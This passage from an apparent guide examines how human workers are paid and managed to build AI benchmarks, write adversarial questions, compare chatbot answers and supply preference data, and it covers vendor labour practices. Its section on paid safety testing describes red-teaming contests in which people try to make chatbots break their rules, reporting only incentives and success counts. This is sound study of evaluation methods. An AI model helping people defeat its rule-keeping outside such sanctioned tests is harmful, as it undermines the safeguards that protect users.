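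Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions, and the organisers and other experts made the final choice. This is better than paying for any question that defeats the models. However, the instructions did not require reviewers to verify a whole solution if it would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a question meant to be hard for a specialist.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research laboratory that builds AI systems for science, claimed that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Its AI agent had searched the literature, and experts had checked a sample of the results. After a review by their own experts, the organisers put the rate of problems in those subjects at about 18%. They had already offered rewards for reports of errors and removed some questions, and they now announced a version that they would keep revising. The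 two figures differ partly because FutureHouse counted answers contradicted by published research, while the organisers counted answers disputed by expert reviewers.

Physics questions seem to have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions its researchers examined closely had incorrect or physically impossible answers. They also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. In one, about metal fatigue, the answer key was based on a limit of 10 million cycles, although 1 million is an equally standard choice.

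Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the Chinese technology company Alibaba, carried out the largest audit, *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the corrections changed only the written explanation, which does not affect scores, so more than 668 of the original answers were right.

One corrected question concerned a method for speeding up a language model, in which a second model drafts text and the main model accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often the main model accepts a draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was "less than always", because of small rounding differences between computer operations. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", which is correct in theory. Any model that had given this answer would originally have been marked wrong,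 which helped the question get into the dataset.

The seven models in the main comparison scored about 8 to 12 points higher on the corrected version of the text questions than on the original. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, they gained 30 to 40 points. GPT-5.2, for example, gained 9.95 points on all the text questions and 38.04 on the changed ones. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that the changes affected about a quarter of the text questions. If all of those had wrong answers in the original, a perfect solver would have scored only about 75% on it.

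The gains may overstate how bad the original was. Zhai and colleagues used leading models to flag suspicious questions and suggest some corrections, so their changes may favour answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but they focused mostly on the questions the models had flagged. The corrections did not change the order of the seven models, so the original was still good enough to rank them, though it was less reliable for measuring how close any of them was to expert knowledge.

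### Paying people to test a model's safety

Some developers pay people to look for ways to make a chatbot break its rules. These tests have no answer key, so someone has to judge whether a reply broke a rule, and testers who are paid per success have a reason to exaggerate.

Ganguli and others (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, avoided this by paying most of their 324 workers a fixed amount for each set of conversations and the rest by the hour, regardless of the result. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the almost 39,000 attempts. The data therefore mostly reflects what those 50 thought to try, and a cap on each person's attempts would have made it more varied.

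Since 2025, companies have also run public competitions with large prizes. In one that Zou and others (2025) describe, entrants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI systems in 44 situations. More than 60,000 succeeded, an average of 62 for each combination of system and situation. The first few successes for each combination probably taught the organisers much more than later ones.

| How the tester earns money | What it encourages | Main problem |
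|---|---|---|
| Hourly or fixed pay | Patient searching | No extra reward for a difficult discovery |
| Payment per success | Many successes | Repeating one success with small changes |
| Leaderboard | Many successes by the people near the top | Others stop when they can't catch up |
| Prize for the first success | One difficult result | Most entrants earn nothing and keep partial results to themselves |

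Leaderboards, like accuracy bonuses with a very high threshold, mainly motivate people who are close to winning. A prize for the first success gives people no reason to submit copies, but it can leave the organiser with a single example.

In 2025, OpenAI limited copies in a different way in a $500,000 contest to find flaws in one of its free models. Each team could submit at most five findings, which judges scored on qualities such as severity, novelty and whether others could reproduce them. This limit gives teams little reason to submit variations of one finding, and judges have fewer weak entries to read. But teams with more than five good findings have to leave some out.

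### Repairing the pay rule

The most important fix is to pay the bonus only after other people have confirmed the writer's answer. These checkers should answer the question themselves, without seeing the writer's answer or the model's, so that they don't simply approve the answer they are shown. For the example with 1,000 questions, the table shows the share of accepted questions that still have wrong labels, assuming that each checker is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others.

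| Check before paying | Model 90% accurate | Model 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 84% |
| One checker agrees with the writer | 5% | 37% |
| Two checkers agree with the writer | 0.6% | 6% |

One checker is enough for many purposes when the model is 90% accurate, but not when it is 99% accurate. The extra checks cost little because only the apparent successes need them. At 99% accuracy there are 59 apparent successes, so checking each one twice at 10 cents a check costs $11.80, compared with $150 in base pay for writing the 1,000 questions.

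Two checkers also reject 19% of the real mistakes, and they reject more as the questions get harder. If each checker is right only 70% of the time, both will agree with a correct writer on 49% of the questions. Ambiguous questions may also mislead both checkers in the same way, which would make the table's figures too optimistic. Very hard questions therefore need checkers who are experts in the subject and have enough paid time to work through the solution.

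Workers should be able to learn how they are doing without waiting for the check. With Attenberg and colleagues' provisional bonus, they see the model's answer immediately and receive the money later. Base pay should cover the time they spend on failed attempts, which become more common as models improve. Expert feedback to the writers made questions harder for models in the experiment by Nangia and colleagues, and writers can also learn from it why a checker rejected a question.

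The requester should also reward variety. Suppose a worker discovers that a model confuses two date formats and writes 50 successful questions about it. At 15 cents each, the worker earns $7.50 for one discovery. If instead the first confirmed question about a weakness pays $1, the second 50 cents, the third 25 cents and later ones nothing, the worker earns $1.75 and has a reason to look for something else. Three examples may be too few to correct the weakness through training, but the requester can order more as an ordinary writing job.

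Software can flag questions that share most of their words, but a person has to decide whether two differently worded questions exploit the same weakness. The requester should explain beforehand that repeating a known weakness earns no bonus, and show workers which weaknesses others have already found, so that nobody spends an hour on a repeat. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers existing questions to edit until the model fails, which would keep the subjects closer to those of ordinary questions. Keeping some of the questions that the model answered correctly would also help.

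Writers also need a way to dispute a rejection, especially on specialised questions, where the writer may know more than both checkers. A requester can ask the writer for a short explanation and a source, then pay a third expert to read them. If the expert agrees with the writer, the writer should get the full bonus, and the checkers should see the explanation before they judge similar questions.

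## Designing the comparison question for language-model answers

Suppose raters compare two language-model answers about how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Answer A is short and confident and begins with a hot wash, which can set the stain. Answer B is twice as long, hedges often and begins with cold water. One rater picks B because it is right, another picks B because it is longer, and a third picks A because it sounds confident. The requester records only the letter, so the first two raters' labels are identical. The design of the question affects how many raters choose an answer because it is right.

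### Showing answers side by side

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) tested what happens when raters see one text at a time. The researchers took 200 human-written short stories and had GPT-2, an early language model, write stories from the same prompts. They cut every story to at most 150 words, so length could not explain the ratings. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Some workers saw only human stories, some only GPT-2's, and some both together. Three English teachers also rated all the stories, scoring the human and GPT-2 stories a week apart. The table shows how many points higher the human stories scored.

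| Quality | Workers, one story at a time | Workers, both stories together | Teachers, one story at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.19 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Likability | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The first column averages three runs of the same job on different days with different workers. The human stories' average relevance varied from 3.46 to 3.71 between runs, which is more than the gap between human and GPT-2 stories. A researcher who ran the job once could have concluded that GPT-2 wrote as well as people.

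Showing workers both stories together mainly lowered their ratings of GPT-2. They still disagreed with one another, with Krippendorff's alpha at 0.20 or below on every quality. Many workers were probably not reading the stories. Across the experiments, an average of 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent under 40 seconds on a task. Mechanical Turk's timer overstated the time spent because workers accepted several tasks at once. Karpinska and colleagues calculated from the gaps between submissions that one worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds had actually averaged 22. Having teachers rate 200 stories cost only 30% more than using the workers.

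A human-written text is no longer a dependable benchmark for raters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had Prolific workers rate answers from four models and from humans on a scale of 1 to 5. The human answers ranked third of the five sources in one group of raters and narrowly last in another. Raters can still compare two model answers side by side, but their choice does not show whether both are bad.

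Ranking several answers at once gives more comparisons for less reading. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and the rater reads four answers instead of the twelve shown in six separate comparisons. But the six pairs are not independent, because a rater who mistakenly puts the best answer last gets three of them wrong. Separate comparisons can also expose careless raters. Someone who clicks at random will contradict themselves in a quarter of all sets of three answers, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A ranking can't contain such contradictions. Hosking and colleagues cite earlier research that found raters agreed most when they scored several outputs for the same input, but they showed only two at a time because they expected five full answers to tire people.

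### Choosing the scale and deciding about ties

The simplest scale has two options, A or B. A graded scale also records how much better the preferred option is. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, had 20 designers compare app screens on a four-option scale, where either screen could be "better" or "much better" than the other. They left out a neutral option to encourage the designers to express even slight preferences.

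Agreement between two designers fell from 62% to 39%, and alpha from 0.25 to 0.10, when the strength of their preferences was counted as well as the direction. The lower figures exaggerate the disagreement because they treat "better" and "much better" as if they were opposite answers. Still, the designers used the scale very differently. The share of mild answers ranged from 6% for one designer to 99.5% for another, so "much better" meant far less from the first than from the second.

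Strength of preference was somewhat informative on average, since kinds of screen with more "much better" answers also had more agreement about the winner (a correlation of 0.77 across 20 kinds). A requester can therefore collect strength, but should compare it with the same rater's other answers before using it. The study had no group with only two options, so it cannot show whether offering four changes which screen people choose.

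Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied the scale on the same items, but used scores for single items instead of comparisons. Twelve graduate students each scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in random order and with fractions allowed. Six language models scored the same items. The students' and models' average scores agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10. The students' averages were highly reliable on all three scales, but averages of twelve people usually are. If one person's scores have a reliability of 0.5 (1 is perfect), the average of twelve has a reliability of 0.92. The result matters most to a requester who wants to replace people with a model, since it doesn't show which scale makes people judge better.

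Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, had experts score AI search answers on separate qualities and also rank pairs overall. Chatbot Arena lets voters choose a tie or mark both answers as bad. Neither project compared the question with and without a tie option, so the case for or against offering one rests on arithmetic.

Suppose a job has 1,000 pairs of answers and raters can see no difference in 300 of them. In the other 700, each rater picks the better answer 90% of the time. Without a tie option, raters guess on the 300, and two raters agree on 72% of all pairs. If they use a tie option honestly, they agree on 87%, and the requester no longer trains a model on 300 random labels.

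A tie is the easiest answer for someone who has not read the text, and it can hide useful slight preferences. Whether to offer one depends on how many labels the requester buys for each pair. With many raters per pair, a forced choice shows close calls as even splits, as it did for 106 of the 600 pairs of app screens. With one rater per pair, the requester can't tell a guess from a preference, so a tie option is worth having. It should have separate buttons for "equally good", "equally bad" and "I don't know enough to judge", because the requester would use each answer differently.

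### Asking one question or several

Hosking and colleagues tested what a single overall score captures. They collected 900 answers to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. One group of workers marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, and another rated its overall quality by whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. Part of this difference may come from workers overlooking errors, which would make errors seem to matter less than they do.

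Asking about each quality of an answer separately also has problems. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written to a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although changing the prompt doesn't make a fact false. People seem to form an overall impression first, which then affects their other judgments.

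Filling in the error checklist also influenced workers' overall scores, which followed the listed errors more closely than the scores of people who never saw the list. A requester who wants to know what people naturally prefer should ask the overall question first, or give the checklist to different raters. A requester who wants accuracy to count for more can put the checklist first, but the resulting preferences will partly reflect the requester's list.

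*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* had experts in seven fields compare long answers and explain their choices. It recommends replacing the single overall score with judgments of aspects such as factual accuracy and completeness.

Separate scores let the requester decide how much each quality counts. Wu and colleagues' training reward combines the scores for essentials such as factual grounding into one factor, which multiplies the score for everything else. Apart from a small adjustment for stability, that factor is the geometric mean of the essential scores. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.2 give 0.58, compared with 0.73 for an ordinary average, so good style compensates less for a serious failure.

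### Judging clause by clause

Dividing an answer into small pieces can make judgments of accuracy more consistent. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 120 long summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Experienced freelancers judged whether the summaries were faithful to the originals, either by scoring a whole summary at once or by marking each clause as faithful or not. In the second method, the score was the share of faithful clauses.

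Three people rated each summary under each method. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters averaged 14.0 for whole summaries and 7.8 for clauses. Clause scores vary less almost automatically, because each one averages a couple of dozen yes-or-no judgments. For the stories, the whole-summary scores also came from an earlier project with different raters. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, but the clause scores gave more precise estimates and show where the errors are.

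Judging a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries similarly to judging all of them (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), although the half is part of the full set, which inflates the correlation. The spread between raters rose by 30% to 40% but was still smaller on average than with whole-summary scoring.

A requester could have raters mark any wrong clauses in both answers before choosing the one they prefer. This would catch the hot wash in the wine example, but not an important omission or a tone that doesn't suit the question.

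### Allowing time to check facts

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and collected 1,500 answers in all. Workers marked errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Wording | Answers with a factual error, according to workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
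| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers marked the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most (24.6%, against 12.5% and 20.3% for the other styles). The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 answers per style, so the differences between them are uncertain. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But even 13%, the low end of the margin of error for confident answers, would be six times the workers' rate.

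The instructions asked workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay made such checks unlikely. Workers got 60p per pair, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than 2 minutes 50 seconds. In that time a worker answered seven error questions about each of two answers, which left about 12 seconds per question.

Freelancers in Krishna and colleagues' study took a median of 41 seconds per clause to check a summary against a document they already had, and they caught planted errors with 93% accuracy. At that speed, checking a summary of about 230 words would take roughly 13 to 20 minutes. Highlighting the relevant passages saved time on the first few clauses, but overall raters were no faster or more accurate, and most said they still had to read the whole document.

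Few requesters can pay for 13 minutes of checking per answer. It is cheaper to have trained people check the facts in a sample of answers while ordinary raters judge the other qualities that matter. Wu and colleagues divided their experts in a similar way: one group scored answers as a user would see them, and the other also saw an AI judge's reasoning and the cited evidence. Because people who see a model's reasoning may trust it too much, senior experts settled the differences.

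### Marking passages before choosing

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked raters for more than a choice. Each rater saw a question, a source document and two long answers from a small language model, then:

1. highlighted passages they liked or disliked
2. ticked reasons for each from a list of 20 kinds of merit and 19 kinds of fault, with the option of adding a comment
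3. chose the better answer and briefly explained why

Raters marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer and only 0.5 liked ones. The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for only choosing the better answer. At a hypothetical $15 an hour, each pair would cost $1.90 instead of $1.75. The extra cost is small because reading took most of the time. Raters agreed moderately on the better answer (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on which passages to mark. However, a rater who left a passage unmarked might still have accepted another rater's complaint about it.

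The researchers then had the language model rewrite its answers to fix the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite made a new training pair, with the later version as the preferred answer. They trained copies of the model on different kinds of pair, and four people compared the copies' answers to 40 new prompts. Scores are on the Elo scale, best known from chess.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo score |
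|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 1383 |
| Raters' choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewriting | 1,303 | 1634 |

A gap of 169 points means the best model would beat the one trained on ordinary choices about 73% of the time. With only 263 human comparisons, the margin of error puts that gap between 4 and 247 points. Most of the gain remained when the number of pairs was the same, so it came mainly from the rewriting and not from more data.

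The best model didn't train on the raters' final choices, so the experiment shows that marked faults are useful for training but doesn't show whether marking them leads to better choices. Raters marked nine faults for every merit, which may have primed them to pick the answer with fewer faults, as Hosking's checklist did. Someone who wants both marks and choices could have some raters choose without marking and see whether the winning answers change.

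### Finding raters' habits in the data

To detect a preference for one side, software can randomly decide which answer goes on the left and record the placement. An unbiased labeler should then choose the left answer about half the time. In 1,000 choices, chance alone would rarely take that share outside 47% to 53%. Someone who clicks left without reading on a tenth of the pairs, and judges the rest properly, will choose left about 55% of the time.

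This test can raise false alarms when many people judge the same pairs. In *DesignPref*, screen B won 51.2% of 12,000 choices. That would suggest a bias toward B if the choices were independent, but the 20 designers all judged the same 600 pairs. If everyone saw the screens in the same positions, the margin of error would be about 2 points, and a few attractive screens in the B position would be enough to explain the result.

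**A preference for length.** Hosking and colleagues found that workers preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. A high win rate for longer answers does not prove bias, because longer answers are sometimes better. To check for bias, the requester can have experts with plenty of time judge some of the same pairs. If workers choose the longer answer 70% of the time and experts 58%, the 12-point gap is probably due to the workers' bias toward length. The requester can also add sentences with no new information to a few answers and count how often workers prefer the padded version to the original.

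Giving both models the same length limit removes much of the length bias, but it hurts answers to questions that need detail. Cutting answers afterwards, as Karpinska and colleagues did with stories, is worse because it may remove an essential step.

**A preference for the middle of the scale.** The requester can compare each rater's share of mild answers and ties with other raters' shares on the same pairs. A few pairs with an obvious winner help to separate timid raters from those who happened to get close calls. A rater who calls a fluent, correct answer only "better" than gibberish is avoiding the ends of the scale, and the requester should use only the direction of that rater's choices.

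To test whether raters prefer confident wording, the requester can write the same facts in two ways, one cautious and one assured, and ask which answer is more accurate. Careful raters should call it a tie or split evenly. If raters choose the assured version 70% of the time, they are judging accuracy by tone, and their choices on ordinary pairs will reward models for sounding certain.

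## How AI laboratories and vendors pay and manage preference raters

Even when a comparison question is well designed, the quality of the answers depends on who gives them and what they earn. Between 2019 and 2024, some AI laboratories described in detail how they chose and supervised their raters. More recently, news reports about vendors have filled some of the gaps.

### Laboratory practice from 2019 to 2024

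In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI had raters from Scale AI pick the best of four texts. Two raters picked the same text 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with 25% for random guessing. An earlier version of the job asked for scores from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the model changed.

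Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted to avoid a problem from that project, in which the raters had liked summaries that the researchers thought poor. They hired people through Upwork, Scale AI and another labelling company, Lionbridge, to compare summaries of Reddit posts, and kept in close contact with them:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves before writing the instructions.
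2. New raters did paid training. On some items they saw at once which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed.
3. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale.
4. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement. They discussed hard cases in a chat room and sometimes by video call, and fired the worst performers.

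Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the whole training set, raters agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time. Taking the majority of three raters raised agreement from 72% to 77% on items with enough labels, but the researchers usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

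Collecting about 65,000 comparisons under this supervision took thousands of rater hours and a lot of the researchers' time. Stiennon and colleagues had no loosely managed group for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the pay, the training, the firing or the conversations.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes a four-part screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

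The raters chosen by the test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, who took no test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test therefore didn't visibly raise agreement, but its main aim was to find people who notice harmful text, which agreement rates don't measure. The instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first when raters labelled the training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

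Anthropic screened its raters much more lightly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) started with American Mechanical Turk workers who held the platform's "master" qualification. They looked closely only at the 20 or so who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated, guessing that people who write well also judge answers well.

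Bai and colleagues never filtered raters by agreement, and later found that raters and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. Workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking them. The researchers accepted some of this noise to get more varied data. They also raised pay when workers reported that a newer model took longer to reply.

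Meta bought comparisons on a much larger scale, collecting more than 1.4 million in weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023). Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and marked how much better their choice was, from "significantly" to "negligibly". A reward model becomes less accurate as the chatbot it scores changes, so each round of training needed comparisons of answers from the chatbot's newest version.

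Candidates for the Llama 2 work took four tests. One required them to grade and rank answers and match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. A candidate who agreed with the team 90% of the time would have about an 81% chance of passing, and one who agreed 73% of the time, as often as the OpenAI researchers agreed with one another about summaries, would have about a 5% chance. Meta may have chosen clearer questions than the summary comparisons, but such a strict test selects people who share the company's taste as well as people who are careful.

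Meta also had content managers read the raters' work and approve it, correct it or reject it with written feedback. The managers' criteria, such as correct spelling and consistency with the conversation, suit written answers better than comparisons. Meta found that model performance differed markedly depending on which vendor supplied the written answers, so it still needed its own checks. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta let raters edit the answer they preferred and gave them regular feedback based on reviews of the data.

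The laboratories differed on whether to keep comparisons that raters were unsure about. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which raters expressed the weakest preference, and Meta removed pairs with similar answers for Llama 3. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with raters on 81% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 55% of the "negligibly better" ones, so raters' choices in close calls were hard to predict. But Stiennon and colleagues found that keeping low-confidence labels gave a more accurate reward model than dropping them. A requester who has already paid for uncertain labels should train with and without them before discarding any.

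### What papers from 2025 and 2026 disclose

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish about their training data, found gaps in Meta's later documents. It could not establish whether some of Llama 3's cleaning steps, such as removing overly apologetic answers, applied to the preference comparisons. For Llama 4, it quotes a sentence from the model's documentation about classifiers that help select high-quality prompts and responses. That sentence does not cover who the raters were, what they earned or how often they agreed.

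Machine learning papers have long left out details of how their labels were collected. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined 45 papers whose researchers had collected their own human labels. About half gave too little information to tell what instructions the labellers had received.

Some recent papers give more detail on quality checks. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, lists the events that trigger a review by a senior rater and the faulty pairs that its developers check for, such as two identical answers. Peng, Bigham and Wu reported the hourly pay, time spent and agreement rate for the 20 people who compared app screens in their 2026 study. Readers can judge from these figures whether the raters had time to look properly.

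Other developers now use language models as raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave models the guidelines written for its human raters, along with up to eight labelled examples. For *TaP* (2025), human raters compared 300 pairs of answers that models had also labelled. The humans agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, and the models did so more than 90% of the time. *TaP* cites the close agreement between humans and models, which reached 90% in one case, as evidence that the models' labels reflect human preferences. The models' agreement with one another is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar data can share the same mistakes.

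### The vendor market in 2026

Vendors advertise very different rates for general raters and for licensed professionals. The figures in the table come from Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site that draws on Mercor's own pages, and from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

| Work | Hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 |
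| Average for all AI trainers | $31 |
| Software engineers | up to $120 |
| Lawyers, on Mercor | $60–150 |
| Finance experts, on Mercor | $60–180 |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 |
| Doctors, on Mercor | $110–250 |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 |

Advertised rates are a poor guide to weekly earnings. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or 1.2 hours of work a day at Mercor's stated average of $111 an hour. Those who work on a given day work longer if others are idle, but the typical contractor still seems to be far from full-time. Dagens PS cites a report by Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, about a company that promised Swedish-speaking labellers at least €26 an hour, though workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

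Professionals are expensive partly because much of the work has moved from comparing answers to writing scoring criteria. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", explains this shift. A computer can check whether a program runs, so models can learn programming by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so laboratories pay professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. Other workers check the rubrics, use them to score a model's answers, or write ideal answers.

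For the question about red wine on a cotton shirt, a rubric might require the answer to begin with cold water and not to recommend a hot wash. A rater can mark each point yes or no, so a preference for long or confident answers affects the labels less. But the rubric's writer now decides what counts. If a chemist forgets to include "is short enough to follow while the stain is still wet", raters who score carefully still won't reward brevity. The labels can't show whether the rubric itself is good, so the requester needs a second expert to review it.

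An AI voice interviewed a worker, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, for Mercor and asked specific questions about her résumé. bianet reports that some AI interviewers also analyse a candidate's pace, pronunciation and use of filler words. Fluent speech is probably a poor sign of how carefully someone compares two answers. The short paid task that Kummerfeld recommends would test that care directly.

Katya also had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. Another Mercor contractor, whom the feature calls Chris, said a program called Insightful timed his work to the second, and the company could deduct time it classed as unproductive. If he didn't type for a few minutes, he was asked whether he had been working the whole time. Typing is a poor measure of work on comparison tasks, because a rater has no reason to type while carefully reading two long answers.

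According to the feature, the company says the software is meant to record hours accurately and stop workers from cheating by using AI. Vendors have some reason to worry about this, because they sell their data as the work of human experts and clients can't easily detect a chatbot's answer.

### Workers' accounts of time limits and unpaid work

In a 凤凰网 feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, almost everyone who had worked for Mercor said that requirements grew over the course of a project while time limits and pay shrank. One worker, Katya, earned $8 an hour less on the second of two nearly identical projects, although it also required her to write questions that the model would get wrong.

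Chris said that managers removed people who worked too slowly, so he began to read instructions with the timer off. When he reached the time limit, he stopped the timer and finished the task without pay. In a hypothetical case, a rater who earns $50 an hour and does this on a task that takes five hours but has a limit of three and a half makes $175, or $35 an hour. The client sees a task that took three and a half hours and may conclude that the limit is generous.

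The time limit on a retail specialist's tasks fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots how to write a question they would get wrong. Her account suggests that tight time limits can lead workers to submit the AI-written data that monitoring is supposed to prevent.

Victoria, the contractor who told bianet that she received no pay for tasks over the limit, also said that her project tripled its workforce at about the same time. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks, and she was not paid for time spent waiting for tasks.

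Most of these accounts come from people who asked for anonymity, and workers with complaints may be more willing to talk to reporters. Some of the complaints have reached the courts. bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims about misclassified contractors, unpaid waiting time, screen monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing material. A settlement ends a case without a ruling on whether the claims were true. Surge AI faces class-action claims over unpaid wages and misclassification, and Mercor faces several lawsuits over a security breach that exposed recorded interviews and screenshots of workers' computers.

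### What each form of pay rewards

| Form of pay | How a rater earns more | Likely effect on comparisons | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Work more hours | Time to read, but little reward for concentrating | Experience at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Per task | Finish sooner | Skimming, or choosing by length or tone | Experience at Anthropic |
| Hourly with a time cap | Finish inside the cap | Rushing near the cap, unrecorded work, use of chatbots | Workers' accounts |
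| Removal for low agreement | Match the reference answers and keep the job | Guessing what researchers or other raters prefer | A test by Stiennon and colleagues on labels they already had |

Anthropic's experience comes closest to comparing hourly pay with pay per task. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, while Mechanical Turk workers were much faster. But the two platforms attract different people, so the difference may have little to do with the form of pay.

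A time cap turns hourly pay into pay per task once a task takes longer than the cap. At $20 an hour with a six-minute cap, a rater can earn at most $2 per comparison, so one who needs nine minutes for a difficult pair makes $13.33 an hour on it. If the vendor pays nothing for comparisons that run over the cap, a rater who has spent five minutes on a hard pair does best to pick an answer immediately, so the cap does the most damage on pairs that need the most thought.

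Removing raters for low agreement works like a very large bonus for agreement, because a rater who fails loses all future income from the job. Like peer-agreement payment, it penalises careful people with unusual tastes, and it can also remove good raters by bad luck. If a rater agrees with the reference answers 70% of the time and the vendor removes anyone below 65%, the rater has a 22% chance of falling below that threshold after 50 shared items. If 15% of items are shared, reaching 50 takes about 330 comparisons, or 33 hours of work at six minutes each. A vendor that judges raters after a day or two is therefore relying heavily on chance.

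To test whether removing raters improves the data, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models without the labels of raters who had poorer agreement, and this did not help. Everyone in that dataset had passed the training, and the researchers had fired the lowest performers during the project, so the test covers only moderate differences between raters. It suggests that a vendor gains little by repeatedly cutting the bottom few after proper screening, but it doesn't show that keeping someone who clicks at random would be harmless.

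The Prolific experiment by Liu and colleagues did not compare forms of pay, so laboratories choose between hourly and per-task pay based on practical experience and experiments with other kinds of labels.

### A sample budget

The figures in this budget are invented. A requester wants 10,000 comparisons, which take six minutes each, and pays $20 an hour, or $2 per comparison. The requester mixes in 1,000 gold questions and offers a 50-cent bonus per item, which raters earn on 80% of items.

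| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 10,000 × $2 | $20,000 |
| Gold questions | 1,000 × $2 | $2,000 |
| Bonuses | 11,000 × 80% × $0.50 | $4,400 |
| Total | | $26,400 |

Only the 10,000 ordinary comparisons are useful for training, so each usable one costs $2.64. This figure excludes the raters' training, the experts who write the gold questions and the vendor's fee. Discarded work raises the cost further, as Ziegler and colleagues noted of their own project. If the requester discards a tenth of the comparisons, each remaining one costs $2.93. Sending 15% of the comparisons to a second rater, with the same pay and bonus, brings the total to $30,000, or $3.00 each.

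The choice of rater affects the budget far more than any of these. If the raters are lawyers paid $150 an hour, the top of Mercor's advertised range, base pay is $15 per comparison and the total rises to $169,400, or $16.94 per usable comparison.

Suppose the requester keeps the $2 price but pays it per task. A rater who takes six minutes per comparison still earns $20 an hour, while one who takes three minutes earns $40. The requester's base pay for the job is still $22,000, but the faster rater spends half as long reading each comparison. Some people judge accurately in three minutes, so the requester needs the gold questions to distinguish them from raters who are skimming.

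The 50-cent bonus doesn't remove the incentive to rush, even if the careful rater earns it on 90% of items and the hurried one on 60%.

| | Careful, 6 minutes | Hurried, 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses earned per hour | 9 | 12 |
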